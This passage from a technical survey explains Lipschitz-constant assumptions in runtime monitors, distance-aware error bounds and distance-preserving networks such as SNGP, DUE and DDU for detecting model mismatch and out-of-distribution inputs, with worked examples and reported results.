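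LipSDP and spectral norms also measure distance by Euclidean length, while ModelGuard uses the largest difference in any one coordinate. The function x₁ + x₂ has a Euclidean constant of √2 (about 1.41), but its constant for ModelGuard is 2, because raising both parameters by 1 raises the result by 2. With n parameters, a Euclidean bound must be multiplied by √n to guarantee that it holds for ModelGuard. This would double the bound for the underwater vehicle, which has four parameters.

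ModelGuard could catch some bad values of L with little extra computation, since it already runs the model on thousands of settings and any two of those runs can show that L is too small. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind in ForeReach, a tool that checks a planned sequence of control commands before a robot carries it out. ForeReach needs a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the real robot and its model, which is harder to obtain than ModelGuard's bound because it can't be computed from a network's weights. If two measured differences are further apart than the bound and the measurement error allow, ForeReach does not certify the plan.

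As with any comparison of pairs, passing the test does not confirm the bound. Huang and colleagues saw failures in their experiments when the bounds were incorrect. They also proved that no analysis of the same data can remove the need for an assumption. Two robots can behave identically at every measured point and differ by any amount between those points. A tool that uses only the measurements must give the same answer for both, so without an assumption it has to either return nothing or allow for an unlimited range of motion.

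The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same dependence across its field. Methods that use sampled data to guarantee that no violations occur rely on an assumed Lipschitz constant, while an alternative based on random sampling allows a small share of violations.

### Using the weights instead of L

If the model is a neural network whose weights are available, newer methods can check whether a trace is consistent with it without being given a Lipschitz constant. They calculate a preimage, the set of inputs for which a network's output falls in a stated range. Here the inputs are the parameters and the range is everything within ε of the observed trace, so the trace is consistent exactly when the preimage is not empty.

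*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing bounds on a preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions to an NP problem. It uses random sampling and accepts a statistical guarantee. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a region that is sure to contain the whole preimage. If that region were empty, the trace would certainly be inconsistent for every parameter setting.

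PREMAP2, which Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, can bound the preimage from inside or outside. It replaces each ReLU that might be on or off with straight lines above and below it, which gives simple limits on the network's output. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off, which usually tightens the limits in both. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid result. On control tasks, PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as its predecessor. Björklund and colleagues use it, for example, to certify image classifiers against stickers on traffic signs, so how it would perform on traces from a moving vehicle remains an open question.

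### Recent monitors for models with probabilities

The most direct recent successors of ModelGuard drop the Lipschitz constant and use models that predict probabilities. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) scores each prediction against the state the system enters next. Its monitor reports an interval for the model's average expected score that, with a chosen probability, is correct at every step of the run. One update took about 260 microseconds even for predictions over a million possible states. The interval describes how well the model has predicted so far and gives no assurance about the next step.

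*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of models at once, as ModelGuard does with its parameter space. In one example, a vehicle moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind has raised the true probability to 0.95.

The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, in this example, multiplies it by 1.1 after each successful move to the right and by 0.4 after each failure. If the model is correct, the average factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the score does not grow on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% over the entire run, however long it lasts and however often someone checks the score. With the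 wind, the score typically grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

ModelGuard's firm guarantee applies to traces that pass, whereas here it applies to alarms. A guarantee on alarms suits a monitor that triggers a fallback because it limits needless interruptions, but a run without alarms still doesn't prove that the model is right.

Kurečka and colleagues' full method learns which factors to use during the run. They tested it on 925 combinations of system and model, and false alarms stayed below 5% wherever the model was correct. In runs where an ideal monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm, their method missed the mismatch 5.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a monitor based on Henzinger and colleagues' scores.

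Both methods need a system with a finite number of observable states. The positions, speeds and laser distances in ModelGuard's experiments vary continuously, so engineers would first have to divide them into cells and work out the probabilities of moving between the cells.

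## Error bounds that grow with distance from the training data

ModelGuard can test a model only after the machine has responded. A monitor can also bound a prediction's error before the outcome is known. It measures how far the new input lies from the training data and uses a Lipschitz assumption to convert that distance into the bound.

### From distance to error

Let f be the real process and g the network that approximates it. Their difference, e(x) = f(x) − g(x), is the error function. Engineers know its value at every training point x̄, because they measured f there. If e has Lipschitz constant L_e, the triangle inequality gives, for any new input x,

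‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x̄)‖ + ‖e(x) − e(x̄)‖ ≤ ‖e(x̄)‖ + L_e · ‖x − x̄‖.

The error at the new input is therefore at most the error at the training point plus L_e times the distance between them.

L_e never exceeds the sum of the process's constant and the network's, and it is much smaller if the network follows the process closely. For f(x) = 3x and g(x) = 2.9x, the sum is 5.9 but L_e is 0.1. ForeReach needs a constant of this kind, so engineers have to assume it or estimate it from measurements.

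Suppose a network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from its speed. In the fastest test, at 30 metres per second, the prediction was off by 0.5 metres. Engineers assume that the error changes by at most L_e = 0.8 metres for each metre per second, and the vehicle can tolerate an error of 2.5 metres. The error bound reaches that limit at (2.5 − 0.5)/0.8 = 2.5 metres per second above the fastest test speed, so the monitor must raise an alarm above 32.5 metres per second. If L_e were 1.6, the threshold would be 31.25 metres per second.

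A more distant training point can give a lower bound than the nearest one. With L_e = 0.8, a point 1 metre per second away with an error of 2 metres gives a bound of 2.8 metres. Another point, 2 metres per second away with an error of 0.1 metres, gives 1.7 metres. Both bounds are valid, so the monitor can use the lower one.

### Planning inside a trusted domain

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, used this bound to plan the movements of robots. Their network predicts a robot's next state from its current state and a command, so each input consists of a state and a command together. The trusted domain contains every input within a radius r of some training point, after removal of the points that the network fits worst. Throughout this domain the error is at most

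ε = L_e · b + e_max,

where b is the largest distance from any input in the domain to its nearest training point, and e_max is the largest error at the training points. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L_e is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e_max is 0.1161, so ε is about 0.186.

The robot can end each step up to ε away from the predicted state. To keep it inside the domain, the planner accepts only inputs within r − ε of a training point, which requires r to be larger than ε. Enlarging r also raises ε, because b can grow as large as r. If L_e is below 1, ε grows more slowly than r, and any r above e_max/(1 − L_e) is large enough. In the illustration, this threshold is 0.144. If L_e is 1 or more, the method reports failure.

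Even small errors would add up over many steps, so the robot corrects its course at every step. It uses the network to calculate the command that should bring it to the next planned state, arrives within ε of that state, and starts the next correction from there. The planner also checks that no obstacle lies within ε of the path. This correction needs at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with a separate speed command for each joint qualifies, but a car does not, because it has only steering and acceleration.

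Knuth and colleagues tested the method in three simulations and compared it with an ordinary planner that used a learned model without these checks.

| | Two-dimensional system | Quadrotor | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 9,000 | 9 million | 2,475 |
| Extra points for estimating L_e | 1,000 | 1 million | 275 |
| Estimate of L_e | 0.118 | 0.216 | 0.088 |
| Error bound ε | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
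| Runs | 70 | 100 | 25 |
| Largest deviation from the plan | 0.199 | at most 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Largest deviation, ordinary planner | 15.2 | 153 | 1.27 |

The robots stayed within the bound in every run. In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 runs and the arm completed 20, all without a collision. The arm deviated from its plan by up to 0.107 in those tests, just under its bound of 0.111. Without the corrections, the two-dimensional system strayed from its plan by up to 20.9, even though the plan lay inside the trusted domain.

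These checks run during planning, but the distance test could also serve as a runtime monitor that raises an alarm whenever the current state and the next command lie more than r − ε from every training point.

### What the probability in the guarantee means

Knuth and colleagues estimate L_e from samples. They draw a batch of random input pairs, calculate how steeply the error changes between the inputs in each pair, and keep the largest value. They repeat this for many batches. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three shapes as the batch size grows. One of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper limit, which here equals the Lipschitz constant.

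The method fits this distribution to the maxima and checks the fit with a standard statistical test. It then adds a safety margin to the estimated upper end so that the result is at least as high as the true upper end with a probability of 97.5%. For the quadrotor, the estimated upper end was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011.

The guarantee needs three constants, one for the error function and two for parts of the network. If the estimates are independent, all three are high enough with a probability of 0.975³, or about 93%. This is the probability that the bound is guaranteed at every step of every plan, not the share of runs that will be safe. If any estimate is too low, no run has a guarantee, although many may still go well.

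The 93% figure is approximate because the theory assumes batches of unlimited size. The arm's estimate used only 275 points, although each input has 14 numbers (seven joint positions and seven commands). Passing the goodness-of-fit test also does not prove that the distribution has the assumed shape.

### K-DAREK: from a simple bound to a layered one

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, begin with a bound that needs no separate constant for the error function. They assume that the process and the network both have Lipschitz constant L. Over a distance d, the true value can rise by at most L · d while the network's output falls by the same amount. If measurement noise is at most n, the error is then at most

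2L · d + n.

This formula assumes that the network reproduces the measured value at the nearest training point. Any error there has to be added.

The simple bound is often too loose to use. For example, the function 10 · cos(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the training points are π/2 apart, an input halfway between two adjacent points is 0.785 from each, so the error bound is 15.7 even without noise, although the function only takes values between −10 and 10.

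K-DAREK, the network that Ataei and colleagues designed, obtains a tighter bound by using splines. A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots, and K-DAREK derives its knots from training points. A cubic curve that passes through the true values at four neighbouring knots has an error of at most

M/24 · (product of the distances to the four knots),

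where M bounds the function's fourth derivative. For 10 · cos(x), M is also 10. Halfway between two knots, the distances to the nearest four are 0.785, 0.785, 2.356 and 2.356, which gives a bound of 1.43 instead of 15.7. This requires an additional assumption, because L limits only the slope of the function and not its fourth derivative.

To handle several inputs, K-DAREK combines splines with ordinary layers. Its first block contains a small ReLU network for each number in the input and adds up their outputs. The second block applies splines to the sums. The total bound is

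u(x) = u_spline + L_spline · u_first.

Here u_first is the first block's Lipschitz constant times the distance, L_spline is the factor by which the splines can magnify that error, and u_spline is the splines' own error, which also accounts for the errors measured at the knots. K-DAREK gives each block a Lipschitz constant of √L. With L = 9 and a distance of 0.5, the first block's error is at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the splines can magnify to 4.5. If the splines add an error of 1, the total is 5.5, compared with 9 for the simple bound.

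The layered bound is less secure than the simple one. It assumes that the true function also splits into two such blocks, each with constant √L, which the data don't guarantee. It also assumes that the first block's error grows at a rate of at most √L, but by the reasoning behind the simple bound, two functions that each change at that rate can move apart at a rate of 2√L.

Another difficulty is that the first block measures distance separately for each number in the input. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the new input is (0, 1). Each of its numbers matches the number in the same position in one of the training points, so u_first is zero, although the nearest training point is a distance of 1 away. The spline term may or may not make up for this.

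Ataei and colleagues measured how often K-DAREK is distance-aware, meaning that its error bound rises as an input moves away from its nearest training point. In a task of locating faces in photographs, with each image reduced to two numbers, the bound rose for 73% of test inputs. With 100 numbers per image, it rose for about 95%.

### How often the true value broke the bound

A violation occurs when the true value lies outside the predicted bound. On 10 · cos(x) with 50 training points, K-DAREK had violations at 0.27% of test points, compared with 8.48% for its predecessor DAREK, which uses splines throughout.

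Ataei and colleagues also tested K-DAREK on six real datasets. The table compares its two-layer version with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. Prediction errors are scaled so that always guessing the average gives an error of about 1.

| Data | Violations, K-DAREK | Violations, Gaussian process | Violations, SNGP | Prediction error, K-DAREK | Prediction error, Gaussian process |
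|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0% | 0.05% | 18.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0% | 1.66% | 64.6% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Power plant output | 0% | 0.68% | 58.7% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Red wine quality | 0.75% | 0.91% | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| White wine quality | 0% | 0.70% | 18.1% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| House prices | 0% | 1.33% | 1.3% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

K-DAREK had the fewest violations on every set, but the Gaussian process predicted more accurately. A very wide bound can also easily produce a low violation rate, as Ataei and colleagues acknowledge. In a test on cos(x) with 1,000 training points, K-DAREK had no violations, but its average bound was 2.07 and its typical error only about 0.03. A bound of 2.07 is of little use in this test, because always predicting zero would never be off by more than 1. The Gaussian process had an average bound of 0.02, but its error exceeded the bound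 36% of the time.

Spectral normalisation, which controls the network's Lipschitz constant, kept K-DAREK's error bounds much narrower. When Ataei and colleagues removed it, accuracy hardly changed, but the average bound on 10 · cos(x) grew from 10 to 2,379.

They then supplied values of L that were deliberately too low, on the same function with some noise added.

| Value of L supplied | Average bound | Violations |
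|---|---|---|
| Full value | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| Half | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| One tenth | 0.52 | 44.5% |

Ataei and colleagues attribute the 1.5% to the added noise. The network's prediction error was almost identical in all three cases, so engineers could not have told from its accuracy that L was wrong.

### Fewer collisions in a simulation

The bound can also limit which commands a controller issues. In a simulation by Ataei and colleagues, a car had to reach a goal without hitting other cars, whose behaviour it did not know. One component planned a route without considering the other cars. A safety filter then looked for the command closest to the planned one that would avoid a collision even if the learned model was wrong by as much as the bound allowed.

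With 5% noise on the car's acceleration, 1.8% of runs ended in a collision when the filter used DAREK's bounds and 1.1% when it used K-DAREK's. Each figure covers 450 runs, so the counts were about eight and five. Over all noise levels, there were about 18 collisions with DAREK and about 10 with K-DAREK, each in 1,350 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

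The car also got stuck slightly more often with K-DAREK, in 3.5% of runs instead of 2.8% at the lowest noise level. The success rate at that level was 95.3% with both methods, so in some of the runs where K-DAREK avoided a collision, the car may have got stuck instead.

Ataei and colleagues derived L for this experiment from the simulator's equations. Engineers working with a real car would not have those equations and would have to estimate L, and the result does not show how well the filter works with an estimate.

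### A safety filter with local constants

Estimating the constant separately at each step avoids choosing one for all inputs. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) presents a filter that does this for a controller that steadies a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. During training, a slower controller that plans ahead determines which commands are safe. The system stores the resulting examples, each with a state, a command and a next state that satisfied all the safety limits.

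In operation, the controller finds stored states close to the current one and blends their commands, giving more weight to closer states. The filter then bounds how far the next state can be from each stored next state. If x and u are the current state and command, x̄ and ū the stored ones, and T the time between commands, the distance is at most

(1 + T · L_x) · ‖x − x̄‖ + T · L_u · ‖u − ū‖,

where L_x and L_u limit how strongly the wing's rate of change responds to the state and the command. If the result is smaller than the stored next state's distance from the nearest safety limit, the command passes. Otherwise the controller falls back on a cautious default command or retrains on the current state. Retraining would probably take longer than the millisecond between commands.

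Suppose the states differ by 0.002 and the commands by 0.01, with T = 0.001, L_x = 50 and L_u = 100. The bound is 0.0021 + 0.001 = 0.0031. If the allowed margin is 0.004, the command passes. Doubling L_x and L_u would raise the bound to 0.0042, which exceeds the margin, so the controller would have to fall back.

The filter re-estimates the constants at every step by changing the state very slightly and calculating how the wing's rate of change responds. This gives the steepness at one point, but the bound needs the greatest steepness anywhere between the current and stored states. Kostelac and colleagues leave stronger estimates to future work.

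The practical version of the filter checks each state variable separately, so its bound for one variable leaves out differences in the others and can be too small. Suppose the current and stored states have the same height and command, but their vertical speeds differ by 0.1 metres per second. After a millisecond the heights differ by 0.1 millimetres, while the filter's bound for height is zero. The formula above does not have this problem because it uses the distance between whole states.

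In 1,000 simulated runs, the wing's largest vertical displacement averaged 6.9 millimetres with the new controller, 8.0 with the planning controller alone and 8.1 with a learned controller alone. These results support the controller as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the filter because Kostelac and colleagues do not report how often it triggered a fallback or whether the wing ever exceeded a safety limit.

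### Estimating the constant from the same limited data

A distance-based bound is most useful where data are scarce, but engineers also know least about L there. A finite set of samples can never confirm an upper bound on L, so Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, uses a lower confidence bound instead, a number that lies below the true constant with a chosen probability.

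Keslin proves that this number approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, and suggests lowering the chosen probability to make an overestimate more likely. This helps in practice but does not guarantee an overestimate. If the chosen probability is 10%, the number is below the true constant at least 10% of the time, and possibly much more often.

Methods that claim an upper bound have to add an assumption. Knuth and colleagues assume the shape of a distribution. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, fit a smooth curve to the distribution of all observed slopes and use the point where the curve has almost fallen to zero as their estimate. On five test functions with a single input, the estimates from 100 or more samples were always at least as high as the true maximum slope. For the function with the steepest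 slope, 8.38, the average estimate from 100 samples was 8.97.

Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the sampled region includes a point where the function is steepest. Their example is 1.5 · sin(x), whose steepest slope is 1.5, at x = 0. If all the samples lay between 1 and 2, the steepest slope among them would be at most 0.81, however many there were.

More inputs also require far more data. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved a worst-case limit on the probability that the highest observed slope falls short of the true constant by more than a small amount δ. With n samples and d inputs, it is at most

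3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on d. Halving δ at the same probability takes twice as many samples for one input, eight times as many for two, and 2,048 times as many for six.

Jin and colleagues' work on model invalidation offers a guarantee that does not depend on the number of inputs. For example, about 300 samples are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of new samples will violate the estimated constant. But the samples that do violate it could do so by any amount. The guarantee also covers only samples from the same distribution, which by definition excludes OOD inputs.

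Ataei and colleagues trained K-DAREK on data with a gap between −3 and 3, where the true function had a bump 10 units high. The bound contained the true values throughout the gap for all five functions they tried. In the simplest case, however, the steepest slope is 2.4 outside the gap and 3.0 inside it. A maximum slope estimated only from the data outside the gap would be about 20% too low, so the bound held because it was loose in other ways.

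A narrower bump could have made the bound wrong. If the bump flattened out before the edges of the gap, every measured value would be almost zero, and so would the estimate of L. The bound would then allow almost no error in the gap, even where the function rises to 10.

Engineers can raise their estimate of L_e as a precaution, but this shrinks the region in which the monitor accepts inputs. Doubling L_e halves the permitted distance from each training point, which for the quadrotor's 12 inputs would shrink the accepted volume around a single point by a factor of 4,096.

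### After a fault

Even a correct Lipschitz constant describes the process only as it was when engineers took the measurements. A fault replaces f with a different function, which may have a higher constant. The errors measured at the training points also become outdated.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes wear out and it now needs 10 more metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The input is identical to a training point, so the distance is zero and the bound is still 0.5 metres. The actual error is about 10 metres, but the monitor raises no alarm. A higher L_e would not help, because the formula multiplies it by the distance, which is zero.

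Kostelac and colleagues' filter recalculates its constants at every step, but this may not reveal a fault either. The calculation needs a description of how the wing responds to small changes, and if that description comes from a model of the undamaged wing, the constants will not reflect the damage.

To notice such a change, the system has to compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose the vehicle stops from a speed that differs by 2 metres per second from the nearest training point. With L_e = 0.8 and an error of 0.5 metres at that point, the error bound is 2.1 metres. If the prediction is off by 5 metres and the measurement is accurate, either the constant or the stored error no longer holds, and the monitor should stop relying on the bound. ModelGuard makes a similar comparison over a whole trace, though it depends on its own Lipschitz constant.

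## Networks trained to preserve distance: SNGP and its successors

The error bounds in the previous section use the distance between raw inputs. For photographs, this distance is a poor measure of how similar their contents are, so many detectors instead compare features, the internal values a network computes just before its scores. This works only if an unfamiliar input also has unfamiliar features.

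### Feature collapse

Suppose the training inputs of two classes lie around (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A network can tell the classes apart using only the feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input (1, 1000) then has the same feature value as (1, 0), a typical training example, so no detector that uses only this feature can distinguish them. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it also happens in trained networks. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a network that learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane squeezed the whole plane onto a line, which put an unrelated point on top of one of the classes.

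An upper Lipschitz bound does not prevent this. The feature x₁ has Lipschitz constant 1, and a constant function, which gives every input the same features, has constant 0. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a small Lipschitz constant even forces the features of all possible images into a small region. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, did this on purpose. They found that unfamiliar images mostly landed in gaps between the familiar ones and built a detector on that, but the bound does not guarantee any gaps.

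Ruling out collapse takes a lower bound on distances as well:

L₁ · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, with L₁ above 0.

A function with both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound ensures that if an input is at least d from every training input, its features are at least L₁ · d from those of every training input. The upper bound keeps small, irrelevant changes to the input from moving the features far.

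### How residual layers keep inputs apart

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, used this idea in SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. It requires a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose the correction g has Lipschitz constant α. Since x − y equals h(x) − h(y) minus g(x) − g(y), the triangle inequality gives

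‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ + α · ‖x − y‖.

Rearranging gives the lower bound, and applying the triangle inequality to h directly gives the upper one:

(1 − α) · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − y‖.

The lower bound is useful only if α is below 1. At α = 1, the correction could be g(x) = −x, which would make x + g(x) zero for every input.

Each further block multiplies both factors again, so K blocks give (1 − α)ᴷ and (1 + α)ᴷ.

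| Blocks | Lower, α = 0.1 | Upper, α = 0.1 | Lower, α = 0.5 | Upper, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.331 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 12 | 0.282 | 3.138 | 0.00024 | 129.7 |

With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, two inputs 1,000 apart may end up only 0.24 apart. The features still differ, but the difference would barely affect a detector's output. A smaller α gives tighter bounds but keeps each block close to the identity function, which limits what the network can learn.

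SNGP controls α by constraining the weights. If a correction is a linear layer followed by ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. After every training step, SNGP therefore estimates each matrix's spectral norm by power iteration. If the estimate exceeds a limit c, it applies the spectral normalisation described earlier.

### An output layer that responds to distance

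Distances between features help only if the output layer uses them. An ordinary output layer's confidence depends on the distance from the class boundary, so it can be very confident far from all training data. SNGP replaces this layer with a Gaussian process, which assumes that inputs with similar features have strongly correlated scores. The correlation for features h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart.

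With a single training example and no noise, the variance of the score at a feature distance d from the example is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. If an input is 4 away from the example, three blocks with α = 0.1 keep its features at least 2.9 away, so the variance is above 0.99. Twelve blocks with α = 0.5 guarantee only that the feature distance is at least 0.001 and the variance at least about one millionth.

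SNGP computes class probabilities by drawing ten sets of scores with the calculated means and variances and averaging the resulting probabilities. A high variance brings the probabilities closer together. The final uncertainty therefore reflects both an input's distance from the training data and its distance from the class boundary, which *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) treats as equally important.

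An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP approximates it with about a thousand fixed, random cosine functions of the network's features and a trainable linear layer on top. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per input, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network and 38 for a deep ensemble, which averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

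### Where practice departs from the theory

For image classifiers, Liu and colleagues set the norm limit c to 6, because lower limits reduced accuracy. The lower factor 1 − α is then no longer positive, so the theorem does not rule out collapse. For their language model, they used a limit of 0.95 but applied it to only one layer near the output. The limit of 6 has become standard for images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) still use it for SNGP in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods.

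Even a limit below 1 would not be enough, because SNGP does not apply it to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal signal by its typical spread. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 for this step in trained networks, so a weight matrix with norm 0.9 followed by such a step could have a combined constant of 10.8. They also note that the usual power iteration for convolutional layers underestimates the norm.

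Another gap comes from layers that reduce dimension. The network maps the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features, so L₁ must be 0 over the whole input space. A positive lower bound could still hold on a smaller set, such as natural images, and Liu and colleagues point out that a large reduction in dimension can approximately preserve distances. But an OOD input may lie outside that set.

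*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) partly explains why the method can still work. Under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. In experiments on natural images, this held even with norm limits above 1. The features could therefore retain an unfamiliar shape but lose an unfamiliar fine texture.

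If the features preserved every distance between images exactly, a detector that uses them would be no better than one that compares pixels. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve differences in meaning, but the theorem covers only the distance used in the norm limits, which for images is the distance between pixel values.

### Early detection results

Liu and colleagues tested each part of SNGP separately. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of OOD inputs detected. A perfect detector scores 1.

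| Training data and OOD data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.780 |

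In networks trained on CIFAR-100, the two parts of SNGP helped only when combined. This fits the theory, since preserved distances are useful only if the output layer responds to them. SNGP also did best at recognising requests outside a chatbot's 150 known topics, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.897 for the ordinary language model.

DUE, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, is one of two successors that appeared in 2021. It lowers the norm limit to 3 and extends it to batch normalisation. It approximates the Gaussian process using a few artificial data points that summarise the training features, called inducing points, instead of random functions. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only about 3% longer than for an ordinary network.

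Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) dropped the Gaussian process in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It treats an input as suspect if its features have low density under all of these distributions.

DDU can distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed in two equally common classes, with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in each. An input at 1.5 could belong to either class, but its density is 0.13, so it counts as familiar. An input at 9 has a density of about 0.000000003, so it counts as unfamiliar, even though a classifier that compares the two classes would be almost certain it belongs to the second.

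The next table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two groups ran separate experiments for the SVHN columns, and the last two columns are from Mukhoti and colleagues.

| Method | SVHN, van Amersfoort | SVHN, Mukhoti | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DUE | 0.958 | – | – | – |
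| DDU | – | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

In these experiments, SNGP had no clear advantage over an ordinary network on images of house numbers, where it had looked strongest. The comparison with the original results is not exact, because both groups used a different uncertainty score and measure of success than SNGP's inventors did. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, SNGP scored 0.789 and the ordinary network scored 0.815.

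All of these methods did poorly on harder images. On ImageNet-O, an OOD test set for ImageNet classifiers, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.594 with a standard 50-layer network, compared with 0.507 for ordinary confidence and 0.555 for an ensemble of three. Even a monitor with DDU's score would be of little use.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that these methods detected OOD data well, but their confidence estimates did not match their accuracy when the inputs changed gradually. This is a problem for monitors that rely on an estimated error probability rather than only ranking inputs.

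### Overconfidence on large datasets

SNGP's approximation has a problem that better features cannot solve. Suppose it used only one random function φ. The variance at an input x would then be

φ(x)² / (1 + S),

where S is a sum with one non-negative term for each training example. If each example adds 0.1 on average, a thousand examples divide the variance by 101 and a million divide it by about 100,000. This happens at every x, including places far from all the data. A thousand random functions delay the effect but do not remove it.

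Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve with no training data between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty in that gap was high when it was trained on 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as low there as next to the data. DUE, which differed only in its approximation, stayed uncertain in the gap in both cases, so SNGP's approximation was the cause.

Ataei and colleagues, who designed K-DAREK, also report that SNGP overgeneralises on large datasets, staying confident where it has no data. They call this feature collapse, although SNGP's variance would shrink even if its features were perfectly separated. They add that DUE's few inducing points may leave parts of a high-dimensional feature space uncovered.

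The effect matters for monitoring because a larger training set can stop the monitor from flagging inputs in regions that the new data do not cover, even though more data normally makes a system safer.

### Results from 2026

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on problems where the correct uncertainty is known. It paired real inputs from 13 datasets with target values generated by known random processes. SNGP and a type of Gaussian process came closest to the correct uncertainty. This does not contradict the findings on large datasets, because the training sets had only 336 to 4,771 examples and SNGP used at least 512 random functions. The test also measured the accuracy of the uncertainty rather than OOD detection.

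SNGP also did well on medical images. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained networks on images of white blood cells or of protein deposits called amyloid plaques, then tested them on images from other datasets. SNGP spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes on these images, while an ordinary network remained overconfident. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for brain scans that builds on SNGP's two conditions but puts Gaussian processes throughout the network. This method detected scans with tumours better than earlier Bayesian networks did.

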